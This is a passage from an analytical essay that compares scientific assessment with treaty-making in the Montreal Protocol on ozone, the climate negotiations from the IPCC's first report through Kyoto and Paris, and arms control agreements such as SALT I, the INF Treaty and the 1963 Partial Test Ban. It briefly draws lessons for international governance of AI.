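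The next assessment was the report of the International Ozone Trends Panel, presented on 15 March 1988. NASA had set up the panel of more than 100 scientists in October 1986, after one of its researchers told Congress that satellites showed an unexpectedly fast global decline in ozone. The panel went beyond a normal assessment by re-analysing nearly all the ground and satellite records itself. The Ozone Trends Panel's *Introduction* reported that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7–3.0% from 1969 to 1986, and by up to 6.2% in winter. The panel rejected the satellite claim of about 1% a year because the analysts had made a mistaken assumption about how part of the instrument wore out.

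The panel was confident about Antarctica, where the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone hole. It was more cautious about the decline over Europe and North America, writing that the increase in CFCs and other gases might explain it "wholly, or in part". Benedick told the Senate that the report had implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". That is fair for the Antarctic hole but goes further than the panel did for the northern losses.

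| Claim | State of agreement at signature, September 1987 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs release chlorine that can destroy ozone | Widely shared, but the models left out the surface reactions that matter at the poles | Scientists added those reactions, and expected losses rose |
| CFCs are building up in the air | Measured, at about 5% a year for the two main CFCs | The Ozone Trends Panel called the evidence undisputed |
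| Ozone is falling over populated regions | No statistically significant global trend for 1970–83 | The Ozone Trends Panel found northern losses in March 1988 |
| CFCs cause the Antarctic hole | Disputed, with evidence for chlorine growing | Expedition results from late September 1987, and a firm judgement in March 1988 |
| How large future losses will be | Forecasts ranged from almost nothing to 10% or more, depending on emissions | Observed losses turned out larger than the models had predicted |
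| What governments should do | *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* recommended research, not controls | The treaty's own panels began advising on further limits |

Before they signed the Montreal Protocol, governments had a shared account of how CFCs deplete ozone and conditional forecasts of future depletion. They did not have observations of depletion over populated regions or proof of what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The shared account also left out the reactions that were doing the most visible damage.

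### The dispute over sequence

Scholars disagree more about what these dates mean than about the dates themselves. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives the leading role to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and sometimes took over the channels through which decisions were made. Haas argues that their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and that this changed the situation for everyone else.

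The order of events supports this account, since the United States and much of its industry had shifted their positions before the formal talks began. It also suggests that scientists did not have to persuade every government if they persuaded a sufficiently influential one. However, Haas relied partly on more than 35 interviews, and people who took part in a successful negotiation may overrate their own influence.

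Benedick's claim of a "prerequisite" is harder to test. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* appeared before the negotiations opened, and delegations from hostile governments could draw on the same data, but that order alone does not show that the shared data were necessary. His accounts also vary. In the 2001 address he said the probable consequences of ozone depletion had been "strikingly clear for the negotiators", which is hard to reconcile with the speculative science he described to the Senate.

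Rowlands treats scientific agreement as a necessary condition for an effective international regime, along with tolerable costs and fairness between rich and poor countries. He concludes that scientific agreement came in March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. That timing fits his theory if the regime became complete only with the stricter controls of 1990. But the theory cannot explain the original protocol unless governments needed less than full agreement to sign.

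In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson puts more weight on how experts organise an assessment and how officials use it. An international meeting on regulating CFCs in the late 1970s shows why this could matter. The British and French representatives cited "new developments" that had not yet appeared in the scientific literature and that technical experts had given little credence the week before. An observer quoted by Rowlands thought they would have felt less free to do so if European scientists had been more involved in assessing the risk. By 1986, British, French and German scientists had helped write the main assessment, and this tactic was harder to use.

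Of the accounts described here, Parson's seems to fit the dates best. It explains why a decade of separate national reviews achieved so little and why a protocol followed the joint assessment within two years. The joint assessment made it harder to argue against controls by disputing the basic science, but it did not win over opponents of controls. During the protocol talks, Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

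Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argues that scientific findings did not have a fixed political meaning. People who translated them for negotiators could present the same uncertain evidence as a reason to wait or as a reason to be careful. The ozone hole fits her argument well, since it made precaution easier to defend before anyone could explain it. According to Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, Molina similarly recalled that public action had been far from certain in the mid-1980s until the hole emerged. The dates are compatible with Litfin's view but provide little test of it, because it concerns how people interpreted the evidence, not when it arrived.

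Reiner Grundmann is the most sceptical about the need for scientific agreement. His *Ozone and climate* concludes that governments can adopt ambitious goals without it, and his *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) notes that ozone science developed late while protection came swiftly. The dates clearly support him on proof of harm, but not on the mechanism, because by 1987 governments had a widely accepted account of how CFCs destroy ozone. The ozone case therefore cannot show whether states would have accepted costly limits while experts still disputed that account.

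### Law, industry and opinion

Pressure to regulate CFCs also grew in the United States between 1984 and 1987, as the science changed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act under the Clean Air Act, and the settlement gave the agency a timetable for deciding whether to regulate CFCs. Senators then introduced bills that threatened American action with or without a treaty. When asked at a congressional hearing in May 1987 whether these bills had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said yes, according to a note in Haas's article.

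American producers who expected rules at home had a reason to want the same rules for their European competitors. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the talks opened. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific agreement. The threat of domestic regulation explains it equally well, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the EPA would have used the same science to justify its rules.

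Substitutes also mattered. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an article for the treaty's 25th anniversary, argues that technical progress made regulation possible. DuPont identified a replacement for its main CFC product in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". But the argument has limits, since DuPont opposed controls for years after it had the patent. An expert team convened by the EPA estimated in 1987 that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, so manufacturers had little reason to sell them until they expected rules. Litfin, quoted in the article, compares regulation and substitutes to a chicken-and-egg problem.

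Public pressure was weaker than the popular story suggests. In a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. Dialogue Earth also cites a UN history that found very few news stories on ozone in four major countries between 1977 and 1985. Public opinion had more effect in the 1970s, when shoppers stopped buying CFC sprays. It may also have helped in the spring of 1987, when Reagan administration officials tried to weaken the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The press, the public, Congress and scientists ridiculed them, and President Reagan eventually confirmed that the United States wanted strong controls.

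Some governments had no stake in the dispute. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution. The scientific assessments did not address that objection. After the protocol was signed, governments dealt with it by creating a fund to help poorer countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Assessment panels written into the treaty

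The negotiators expected the science to change and designed the protocol accordingly. Its parties must regularly review the limits using assessments by expert panels. They can then tighten the schedule for a listed chemical through an adjustment, which binds every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, organised the first four panels in 1988, covering science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Three remain. Andersen and colleagues, who include a founding co-chair of the technology panel, stress that the panel was open to experts from industry and that governments did not censor the findings. The *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* describes the science panel's procedure, in which the co-chairs choose the scope and the authors, several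 reviewers examine each chapter by post, and a week-long meeting settles the conclusions and the summary. Government delegates do not approve the text line by line.

The panels influenced the negotiations almost at once. After the Ozone Trends Panel's report, scientists calculated that merely stabilising chlorine in the atmosphere, then at about three parts per billion, would make the Antarctic loss permanent. Concentrations would have to return to two parts per billion, which gave the parties a numerical target. At a meeting in Helsinki in May 1989, an EPA official showed delegates how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain under different controls. Governments that had resisted anything beyond a freeze of the two main CFCs two and a half years earlier now backed an early phase-out of many chemicals. The parties agreed to a faster timetable in London in June 1990. Rowlands, who attended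 the London conference, concluded that scientists' growing concern had been a significant force behind the agreement.

By 2005, when Benedick testified, the list of controlled chemicals had grown from eight to over 90. From 1988 onwards, scientific agreement and legal obligation grew together, and each reinforced the other. Governments had asked for much of the science themselves. NOAA counts eight international ozone assessments up to 1998, five of them prepared as direct input to the protocol. Someone who looked only at the finished record of extensive agreement and regulation could easily conclude that all the agreement had come first.

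The ozone panels report to the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who are already bound by limits and can change them. The UN Panel on AI has no such audience, so it cannot yet affect rules in the way later ozone assessments did.

Even with that route, the parties did not always follow the science quickly. They added methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, to the list in 1992, and industrial countries were due to stop using it in 2005. American growers said the alternatives were too expensive, and experts disagreed about whether they would work. In 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty, and it obtained exemptions that let growers keep using the pesticide after the deadline.

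## Did IPCC findings produce the Kyoto Protocol?

The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1988, so climate negotiators have had far more science prepared for them than ozone negotiators had in 1987. In that time states have adopted three climate treaties: the UN climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Only Kyoto put a legal limit on the emissions of each industrialised country. If scientific findings produce binding rules, the effect should be visible there.

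| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | What followed | Lag | What states had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | Human emissions are "substantially increasing" greenhouse gases in the air | UN climate convention, May 1992 | Just under 2 years | Report emissions and adopt policies. Industrialised states would "aim" to return to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| Second, December 1995 | "Discernible human influence" on global climate | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 2 years | Industrialised states had to keep within national limits for 2008–2012 |
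| Third, 2001 | Greenhouse gases are the "likely" cause of most recent warming | US decision to leave Kyoto, March 2001 | 2 months after the first volume | Nothing new, and one large emitter dropped out |
| Fourth, 2007 | "Very likely" cause | Copenhagen Accord, December 2009 | 2 years | Nothing binding. Countries listed voluntary pledges |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | "Extremely likely" that human influence is the dominant cause | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 2 years after the first volume, 1 after the last | Submit a self-chosen target every five years and report on it, with no duty to meet it |
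| Sixth, 2021–23 | "Unequivocal" | Conference decisions in Glasgow (2021), Dubai (2023) and later | 3 months to Glasgow | No new treaty |

The later wordings correspond to probabilities. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the fifth and sixth reports, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) describes the change in wording as slow and methodical. The IPCC called the warming unequivocal in 2007 but did not use that word for the human influence behind it until 2021.

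Obligations, by contrast, tightened from an aim in 1992 to legal limits in 1997, then loosened to targets that each government chooses for itself. Governments agreed to the strictest rules when the IPCC had reported only a "discernible" human influence on climate.

### The first report and the climate convention

The IPCC wrote in its *16th anniversary brochure* (2004) that its first report had "served as the basis for negotiating" the UN climate convention. The IPCC has an interest in making that claim, but Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the committee that drafted the convention in 1991 and 1992, made a stronger one. In an interview for Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), he said the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC.

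Ripert's reasons were mostly practical. An IPCC working group had already debated what a convention might contain, so the negotiators had earlier work to build on. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, addressed every negotiating session. Scientists also reaffirmed their main findings in an update shortly before the 1992 Rio summit, where governments signed the convention. Agrawala considers Ripert a good witness because he was a diplomat with no scientific stake in the IPCC. This slightly overstates his independence, since he had also chaired an IPCC committee on the participation of developing countries.

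His testimony supports the view that the IPCC helped governments finish a convention, but it does not show that the IPCC's findings made them want one. UNEP had called for a climate convention in a 1985 planning document, three years before the IPCC existed. Soon after the panel's first meeting, and more than a year before its first report, the UN General Assembly asked it to suggest elements for a possible convention.

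The United States proposed an intergovernmental panel partly because its own agencies could not agree. In 1983 the US National Research Council advised a wait-and-see approach, while the Environmental Protection Agency warned of possible catastrophe in an assessment published the same year. Agrawala describes the proposal as a compromise among these agencies.

The convention committed states to very little. Bolin (2007) explains in *The IPCC second assessment report*, a chapter of his history of climate science and politics, that it mainly set procedures and a reporting system and did not "specify any quantitative and binding commitments". In this it resembles the Vienna Convention on ozone, which governments also adopted while they disagreed about limits. Rowlands, who studied global warming alongside ozone, concluded that by the end of 1991 an international regime existed for ozone but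 not for warming. He found that scientific agreement on warming grew from 1988 to 1990 and then met some challenges, that some industrialised states still regarded the costs as intolerable, and that rich and poor countries disagreed about fairness.

### The Berlin Mandate

The talks that led to Kyoto began in Berlin, where the convention's parties held their first conference from 28 March to 7 April 1995. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) describes the adequacy of existing commitments as the central issue for many. In a decision that became known as the Berlin Mandate, delegates found the convention's aim for industrialised countries "not adequate" and agreed to negotiate a protocol or another legal instrument with numerical objectives for those countries. They also agreed that the talks would bring no new commitments for developing countries.

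The IPCC's second report came too late to prompt the Berlin decision. The IPCC accepted it in December 1995, eight months after the mandate. On the opening day in Berlin, according to *Climate Change Convention COP-1 Highlights* (1995), Bolin told delegates that the second assessment would be complete by the autumn. Some accounts still credit the report, including Climate Policy Info Hub, an online guide, which calls the report's finding of a "discernible human influence" an important reason for the decision.

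The looser claim in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*, that IPCC reports were influential in Berlin, may still be right. Delegates had the 1990 report, the 1992 update and a special report from 1994. Negotiators had asked the IPCC for the special report to compare the warming effects of different gases, review what scientists could say about impacts, and evaluate scenarios of future emissions.

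They had also worried that it would come too late. In a speech in May 1994, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who had succeeded Ripert, accused the IPCC of "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome". He said the panel had nourished the idea of a convention, but now that the convention could walk and demanded more food, the panel answered that it had its own programme of work. Estrada later chaired the Kyoto talks.

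The convention explains the timing in Berlin better than any report does, because it required the parties to review at their first conference whether its commitments were adequate, using the best available science. Proposals for strict limits also predated the second report. In September 1994, an alliance of small island states proposed that industrialised countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005.

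### What the second report changed

The report had its clearest effect after Berlin, on the legal form of the targets. Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, an article-by-article history that Estrada reviewed, points out that the Berlin Mandate did not specify whether the targets would be legally binding. The parties took up that question at their second conference, in Geneva in July 1996, seven months after the IPCC finished its second report.

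In Geneva the US under-secretary of state, Timothy Wirth, announced that the United States supported binding targets, together with emissions trading, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin called a "dramatic change of position". The next day, ministers issued a declaration that drew on the American statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (1996). In the declaration (UNFCCC, *Ministerial Declaration*, 1996), they endorsed the IPCC's second report as the most authoritative assessment available, repeated its finding that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", and told their negotiators to agree on "quantified legally-binding objectives".

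Agrawala writes that this one finding gave Wirth and others a rallying cry that it was time to "put the science behind us" and commit to a binding treaty. This is probably the best evidence that an IPCC finding affected Kyoto, because the United States cited the report when it changed its position. But Agrawala relied on Wirth's later remarks, and politicians have good reason to present a policy choice as the plain consequence of science. The United States also conceded more on the form of the targets than on their content. In October 1997 it proposed returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2008–2012, roughly a decade later than the date in the convention it had ratified in 1992.

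Other governments used the same report to argue for delay. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996), more than 20 delegations in Geneva called it a basis for urgent action, while others, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela, Nigeria and Australia, thought it premature to make recommendations. Russia objected that the IPCC had not identified a permissible level of human impact. Iran's delegate said the report confirmed that nobody could scientifically link climate change to greenhouse gases, which is close to the opposite of its finding.

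The delegates could not agree on how to use the report, and they deleted both paragraphs describing their positions. The conference only "noted" the ministers' declaration. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had sent delegates to the November 1995 meeting where governments approved the key scientific summary line by line, but taking part in the approval did not oblige them to treat the summary as a reason to act.

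"Scientific issues were not much discussed in Kyoto", Bolin wrote of the December 1997 conference in *The Kyoto Protocol is agreed and a third assessment begun* (2007). Delegates had used the IPCC's reports to prepare, and in Kyoto they turned to political and technical questions. The reports may have already settled the scientific questions, or the science may have had little influence on the agreement. How the negotiators set the numbers suggests that the second explanation is closer to the truth, at least for the size of the cuts.

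### How the negotiators set the targets

Governments had put forward very different targets, but according to Depledge they hardly discussed the level of the cuts until the last days of the conference. Several had proposed formulas for dividing the effort. Australia wanted to weigh projected population growth and the fossil fuel content of a country's exports, while Norway and Iceland preferred emissions per person and the share of renewable energy. The governments could not agree on any formula.

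On 8 December, Estrada gave the parties until three o'clock the next afternoon to send him their figures. None sent a new official figure, so he drew up a list himself. He started from what governments had already offered, added what he had heard about their latest positions, and tried to get the strongest total he could.

| | Proposed during the talks | Estrada's list, 9 December | Final target |
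|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −5% | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | No formal figure | +5% | +8% |

All figures are changes from 1990 levels. The proposals are only roughly comparable with the final targets because governments had counted different gases and chosen different dates.

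Near the end of the final session, Estrada asked industrialised countries to bring their last figures to the podium. Delegates walked up one by one, and the secretariat typed the numbers into a blank table. The conference adopted the table without debate, apart from Iceland's complaint that its target was unattainable and Luxembourg's request for a footnote. Together, the targets amounted to a 5.2% cut. Depledge calls the method "a form of pledging", although the targets became binding once states ratified them.

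That total was not based on an estimate of tolerable warming. The Geneva ministers had quoted the IPCC's finding that stabilising greenhouse gases at twice their pre-industrial concentration would eventually require cutting global emissions to less than half their then-current level. The ozone negotiators of 1989–90, by contrast, had started with a chlorine concentration and worked out the controls needed to achieve it.

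IPCC scientists had much more influence on how states count emissions. The panel's experts had worked with the OECD to develop the methods that governments use to compile national inventories. They had also calculated global warming potentials, which express the effect of each gas as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. With these figures, negotiators could put six gases into one "basket" and let a country offset a rise in one with a fall in another. Developing countries objected at first that the potentials were inaccurate, but accepted them on 3 December. Parties also asked for the list of emission sources to follow the IPCC's 1996 guidelines. A numerical limit would have been hard to write, and even harder to check, without agreed ways of measuring emissions.

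Agrawala had reached a similar judgement a few months earlier. He thought the IPCC's findings mattered mainly because they started and sustained political concern, and that they had much less influence on what governments then did. He also pointed out that public interest in desertification and biodiversity, the subjects of two other conventions linked to the Rio summit, faded after 1992 while interest in climate change did not. He gave the second assessment part of the credit for the continued interest in climate change.

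### Why Kyoto bound so few

On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, for a resolution on the terms under which the United States should sign any climate agreement (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the resolution. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) describes it as non-binding, with 65 sponsors.

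The senators voted 95–0 to oppose any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that would set new limits for industrialised countries without specific commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for developing countries, so American negotiators could not satisfy both the Senate and the mandate. Because the Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds majority, the vote put ratification out of reach before the negotiators had agreed on any emission limits. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

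The senators' conditions concerned cost and fairness, so a senator could support them without doubting the IPCC. Some senators did doubt it, and one placed in the record an article by the physicist Fred Singer, a prominent critic of the panel. But senators who later became strong supporters of climate policy, such as John Kerry and Barbara Boxer, also voted for the resolution.

Greater scientific certainty would not have removed developing countries' reasons for refusing emission limits. Industrialised countries had caused most of the build-up of greenhouse gases and were much richer. Brazil and Mexico had distrusted the IPCC in its first years, when few developing countries took part. Drawing on the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, Agrawala explains that they also saw climate change as a development question, not a purely technical one. They successfully pressed for the UN General Assembly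 to take charge of the convention negotiations.

Stronger findings in the third IPCC report did not overcome such objections. Governments approved its first volume in January 2001. In March, President George W. Bush wrote to Hagel and three other senators that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted most of the world and would harm the US economy. He also mentioned gaps in the science. The White House then asked the US National Academy of Sciences for its view. In June the Academy's experts broadly confirmed the IPCC's conclusion about human influence, but Bush did not change his position on the treaty.

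Other states went ahead with the protocol and settled its detailed rules at Marrakech in November 2001. Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent (2003), who trace the talks from The Hague to Marrakech in *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol*, call it a landmark in international environmental law. That is fair, since no earlier treaty had set national limits on carbon dioxide emissions. But the protocol could take effect only once it was ratified by states that had produced 55% of the industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States alone had produced 36%. It entered into force in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

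Russia's target required no cuts, because its emissions had already fallen sharply when the Soviet economy collapsed. Canada's emissions rose well above its limit, and in December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take on targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Kyoto's limits never bound China or the United States, the two largest emitters.

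### From limits to pledges

By the time of the fourth report in 2007, a successor to Kyoto would clearly need both of those countries. That December, a month after the IPCC completed the report, the parties met in Bali, cited its findings and gave themselves two years to reach a new agreement. No other round of climate talks began so directly in response to an IPCC report. Those talks ended in Copenhagen in December 2009 with an accord that a small group of leaders had drafted and that the full conference only "took note" of. Countries then listed pledges that they were free to change.

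The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* presents the Paris pledges of 2015 as driven by scientific findings. The IPCC's fifth report may have encouraged governments to pledge more than they otherwise would have, but it did not start the talks. Governments had decided in Durban in December 2011 to reach a new agreement by 2015, almost two years before the report's first volume came out.

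Of the four rounds of climate talks compared here, two began within months of an IPCC report, in 1990 and 2007, and produced the convention's unenforceable aim and the Copenhagen pledges. The other two began in 1995 and 2011, while the next report was unfinished, and produced Kyoto and Paris. Four cases are far too few to suggest that a new report makes a treaty weaker, but they don't support the idea that it makes one stricter.

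The Paris Agreement obliges each party to prepare a national target, submit a new one every five years, and report on its progress. Each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. With the Senate vote in mind, American officials insisted in the last hours of the conference on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence about industrialised countries' emission cuts, because a new binding target would probably have needed Senate approval.

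Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, however, and a weak obligation on all the large emitters may reduce emissions more than a strict one on a shrinking group. The agreement's membership has not been stable either. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, the same month President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the climate convention and the IPCC.

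The IPCC's sixth report, the first to call it "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land", has not led to a new treaty. In Glasgow in 2021 governments agreed to phase down coal power that does not capture its emissions, and in Dubai in 2023 they called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Neither decision created a new legal limit for any country.

In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and concluded that states do not have complete freedom in setting their targets under the Paris Agreement. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets treaties that are. An assessment can therefore affect what existing obligations require, even when governments will not negotiate new ones.

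Since 1990 there has always been a fairly recent IPCC report, so any climate treaty would have come after one, whatever its cause. The IPCC's confidence also did not predict what a treaty would contain. Scientists were more certain about climate change in 2015 than in 1997, so one would probably have expected the Paris Agreement to be stricter than the Kyoto Protocol, but it was not.

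## Which arms control treaties were made without a prior scientific risk assessment?

Governments accepted their strictest climate limits while the IPCC's findings were still cautious. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles with no joint expert assessment of the danger at all. These missile treaties contradict the idea that states must agree on the science of a dangerous technology before they will limit it, though not the narrower claim about necessity by Pouget and colleagues, which did not cover missiles.

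The table sorts the main arms control treaties by the expert work on the danger that existed when governments signed.

| Group | Treaty | Expert work on the danger | How states check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public assessment for the talks | SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | None | Satellites and other national means |
| No public assessment for the talks | INF Treaty, 1987 | None on these missiles | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 |
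| Expert reports on effects | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | UN radiation committee on fallout, 1958 and 1962 | Each state's own detection equipment |
| Expert reports on effects | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | UN Secretary-General's report on nuclear weapons, 1967 | International inspection of civil nuclear sites |
| Expert reports on effects | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | UN report of 1969, World Health Organization report of 1970 | No inspections |
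| Expert reports on effects | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same two reports | Inspections, including of private factories |
| Evidence mainly from humanitarian bodies | Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Red Cross meetings of experts, 1989–91 | No inspections |
| Evidence mainly from humanitarian bodies | Landmine ban, 1997 | Red Cross and charity records of injuries | Mostly states' own reports |

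### How well the groups hold up

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in May 1972 with two agreements. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. No panel had reported to the two governments on how likely nuclear war was, or on whether missile defences made it more likely. American scientists had argued about missile defence in print and before the Senate, but that debate was domestic. The negotiators could have used a UN expert report on the effects of nuclear weapons, public since 1967, but there is little sign that they needed it.

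Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the same two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Scientists had warned since 1983 that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and the World Health Organization (WHO) had published a report on the health effects of nuclear war in 1984. These findings were an equally good argument for cutting long-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover. Its scope came from a dispute over missiles in Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed a new type and NATO had responded by deploying American ones.

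The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a borderline case. Twelve experts reported to the UN Secretary-General in October 1967, before governments signed the treaty in July 1968 but after the United States and the Soviet Union had presented identical drafts in August 1967. The report may have helped persuade other states to join, but it cannot have shaped the core of the text. The August drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two governments could not yet agree on it.

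Experts may have had more influence on the Biological Weapons Convention, and their reports at least came before it. In 1969 a group of 14 experts reported to the UN Secretary-General on chemical and biological weapons. In 1970 a WHO group estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax spores, released upwind of a city of 500,000, could kill 95,000 people. Governments signed the convention in April 1972. But Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969 after an internal government review.

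For blinding lasers and landmines, the evidence came mainly through the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. It brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts to discuss lasers between 1989 and 1991, and governments adopted a ban in 1995. Its surgeons had treated people injured by landmines for years and published what they saw. In 1996 it published a study of past wars, in which military experts concluded that the mines had been of limited military use. The study did not assess the mines' danger, which nobody seriously disputed.

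### Why governments often did without an assessment

After Hiroshima, governments did not need a scientific panel to tell them what a nuclear warhead does to a city. Gas had injured over a million soldiers in the First World War before states banned its use in 1925. Scientific assessments are most useful when harm is invisible or slow, as with ozone depletion, but most weapons cause visible, immediate harm.

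The obstacle in arms control was usually trust. A state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no limit, so each side wanted a way to detect cheating. SALT I relied on reconnaissance satellites, which could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, but they did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both then added warheads.

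The INF negotiators banned a whole class of missile, which made checking easier because any such missile found would be a violation. They also agreed to inspections on each other's territory, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

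The different fates of chemical and biological weapons are the best evidence that trust mattered more than knowledge of the danger. The same experts assessed both in one report. States banned biological weapons within three years of it, but did not ban the making and stockpiling of chemical weapons until 1993. The danger of chemical weapons was, if anything, better established. But armies still thought them useful, and governments would not give them up without inspections, which took two decades to negotiate.

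States sometimes sign arms control treaties without any means of checking compliance. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed biological ones to deter an attack, so it had less to lose if another country cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union did cheat, expanding a secret biological weapons programme after signing, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The bans on blinding lasers and landmines also lack routine inspections, and the states that joined them mostly thought they could fight without those weapons.

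Verification therefore seems to be a condition for a treaty mainly where a cheat would gain a lot. That qualification will matter for AI.

### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the case where science was available both to measure harm and to detect violations, and we can see roughly what each kind contributed.

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. The following year, the UN General Assembly set up a 15-country scientific committee on the effects of radiation. In its first report, in 1958, the committee found that fallout added little to the radiation people receive from natural sources, but that even small doses might cause genetic damage and perhaps leukaemia. The Soviet members wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to testing, but the majority declined. Protest, including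 petitions by scientists, was still growing.

On 1 July 1958 a different group of scientists, from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries, met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. Their task was to work out how to detect violations if governments agreed to stop nuclear tests. Nobody had asked them whether the tests were harmful or whether to stop them.

After seven weeks the experts agreed that a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten on ships, backed by aircraft, would have a good chance of detecting explosions down to about one kiloton in the air and five kilotons underground. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Underground tests were difficult to identify because earthquakes also shake the ground. The experts estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look just like a five-kiloton explosion, and concluded that inspectors would have to visit the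 sites of suspicious ones.

The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to open negotiations. Their report contained no judgement about risk.

The agreement did not last. The experts had relied heavily on data from a single small underground explosion in Nevada in 1957. New American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given size. American officials now thought the network could police explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, instead of five. Soviet diplomats suspected a pretext. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. When experts from both sides met again in late 1959, they could not agree on a report and submitted separate statements.

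Some of this disagreement was political. American opponents of a ban, including the physicist Edward Teller, had a motive to look for ways to cheat on one, and Soviet officials saw foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections per year, which seismology could not settle. Moscow offered two or three, and Washington asked for seven.

So the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet diplomats agreed in ten days in Moscow to ban tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Each country could detect such tests with its own aircraft and instruments, and the treaty has no inspections. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

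The ban was only partial because of the dispute over inspections. The three governments had spent most of five years negotiating a complete ban, and they state in the treaty's preamble that they still want one. Fear of fallout helps to explain why a partial ban was worth having, since the treaty covers almost exactly the tests that spread fallout. Under the partial ban, the United States and the Soviet Union each went on to carry out several hundred more tests underground.

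In 1976 an international group of scientific experts in Geneva began designing a shared seismic monitoring network. After years of trials, it became the basis of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Technical agreement on monitoring made it possible to write a complete ban, but it was not enough to bring the treaty into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, with verification among the stated reasons, and several other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it either.

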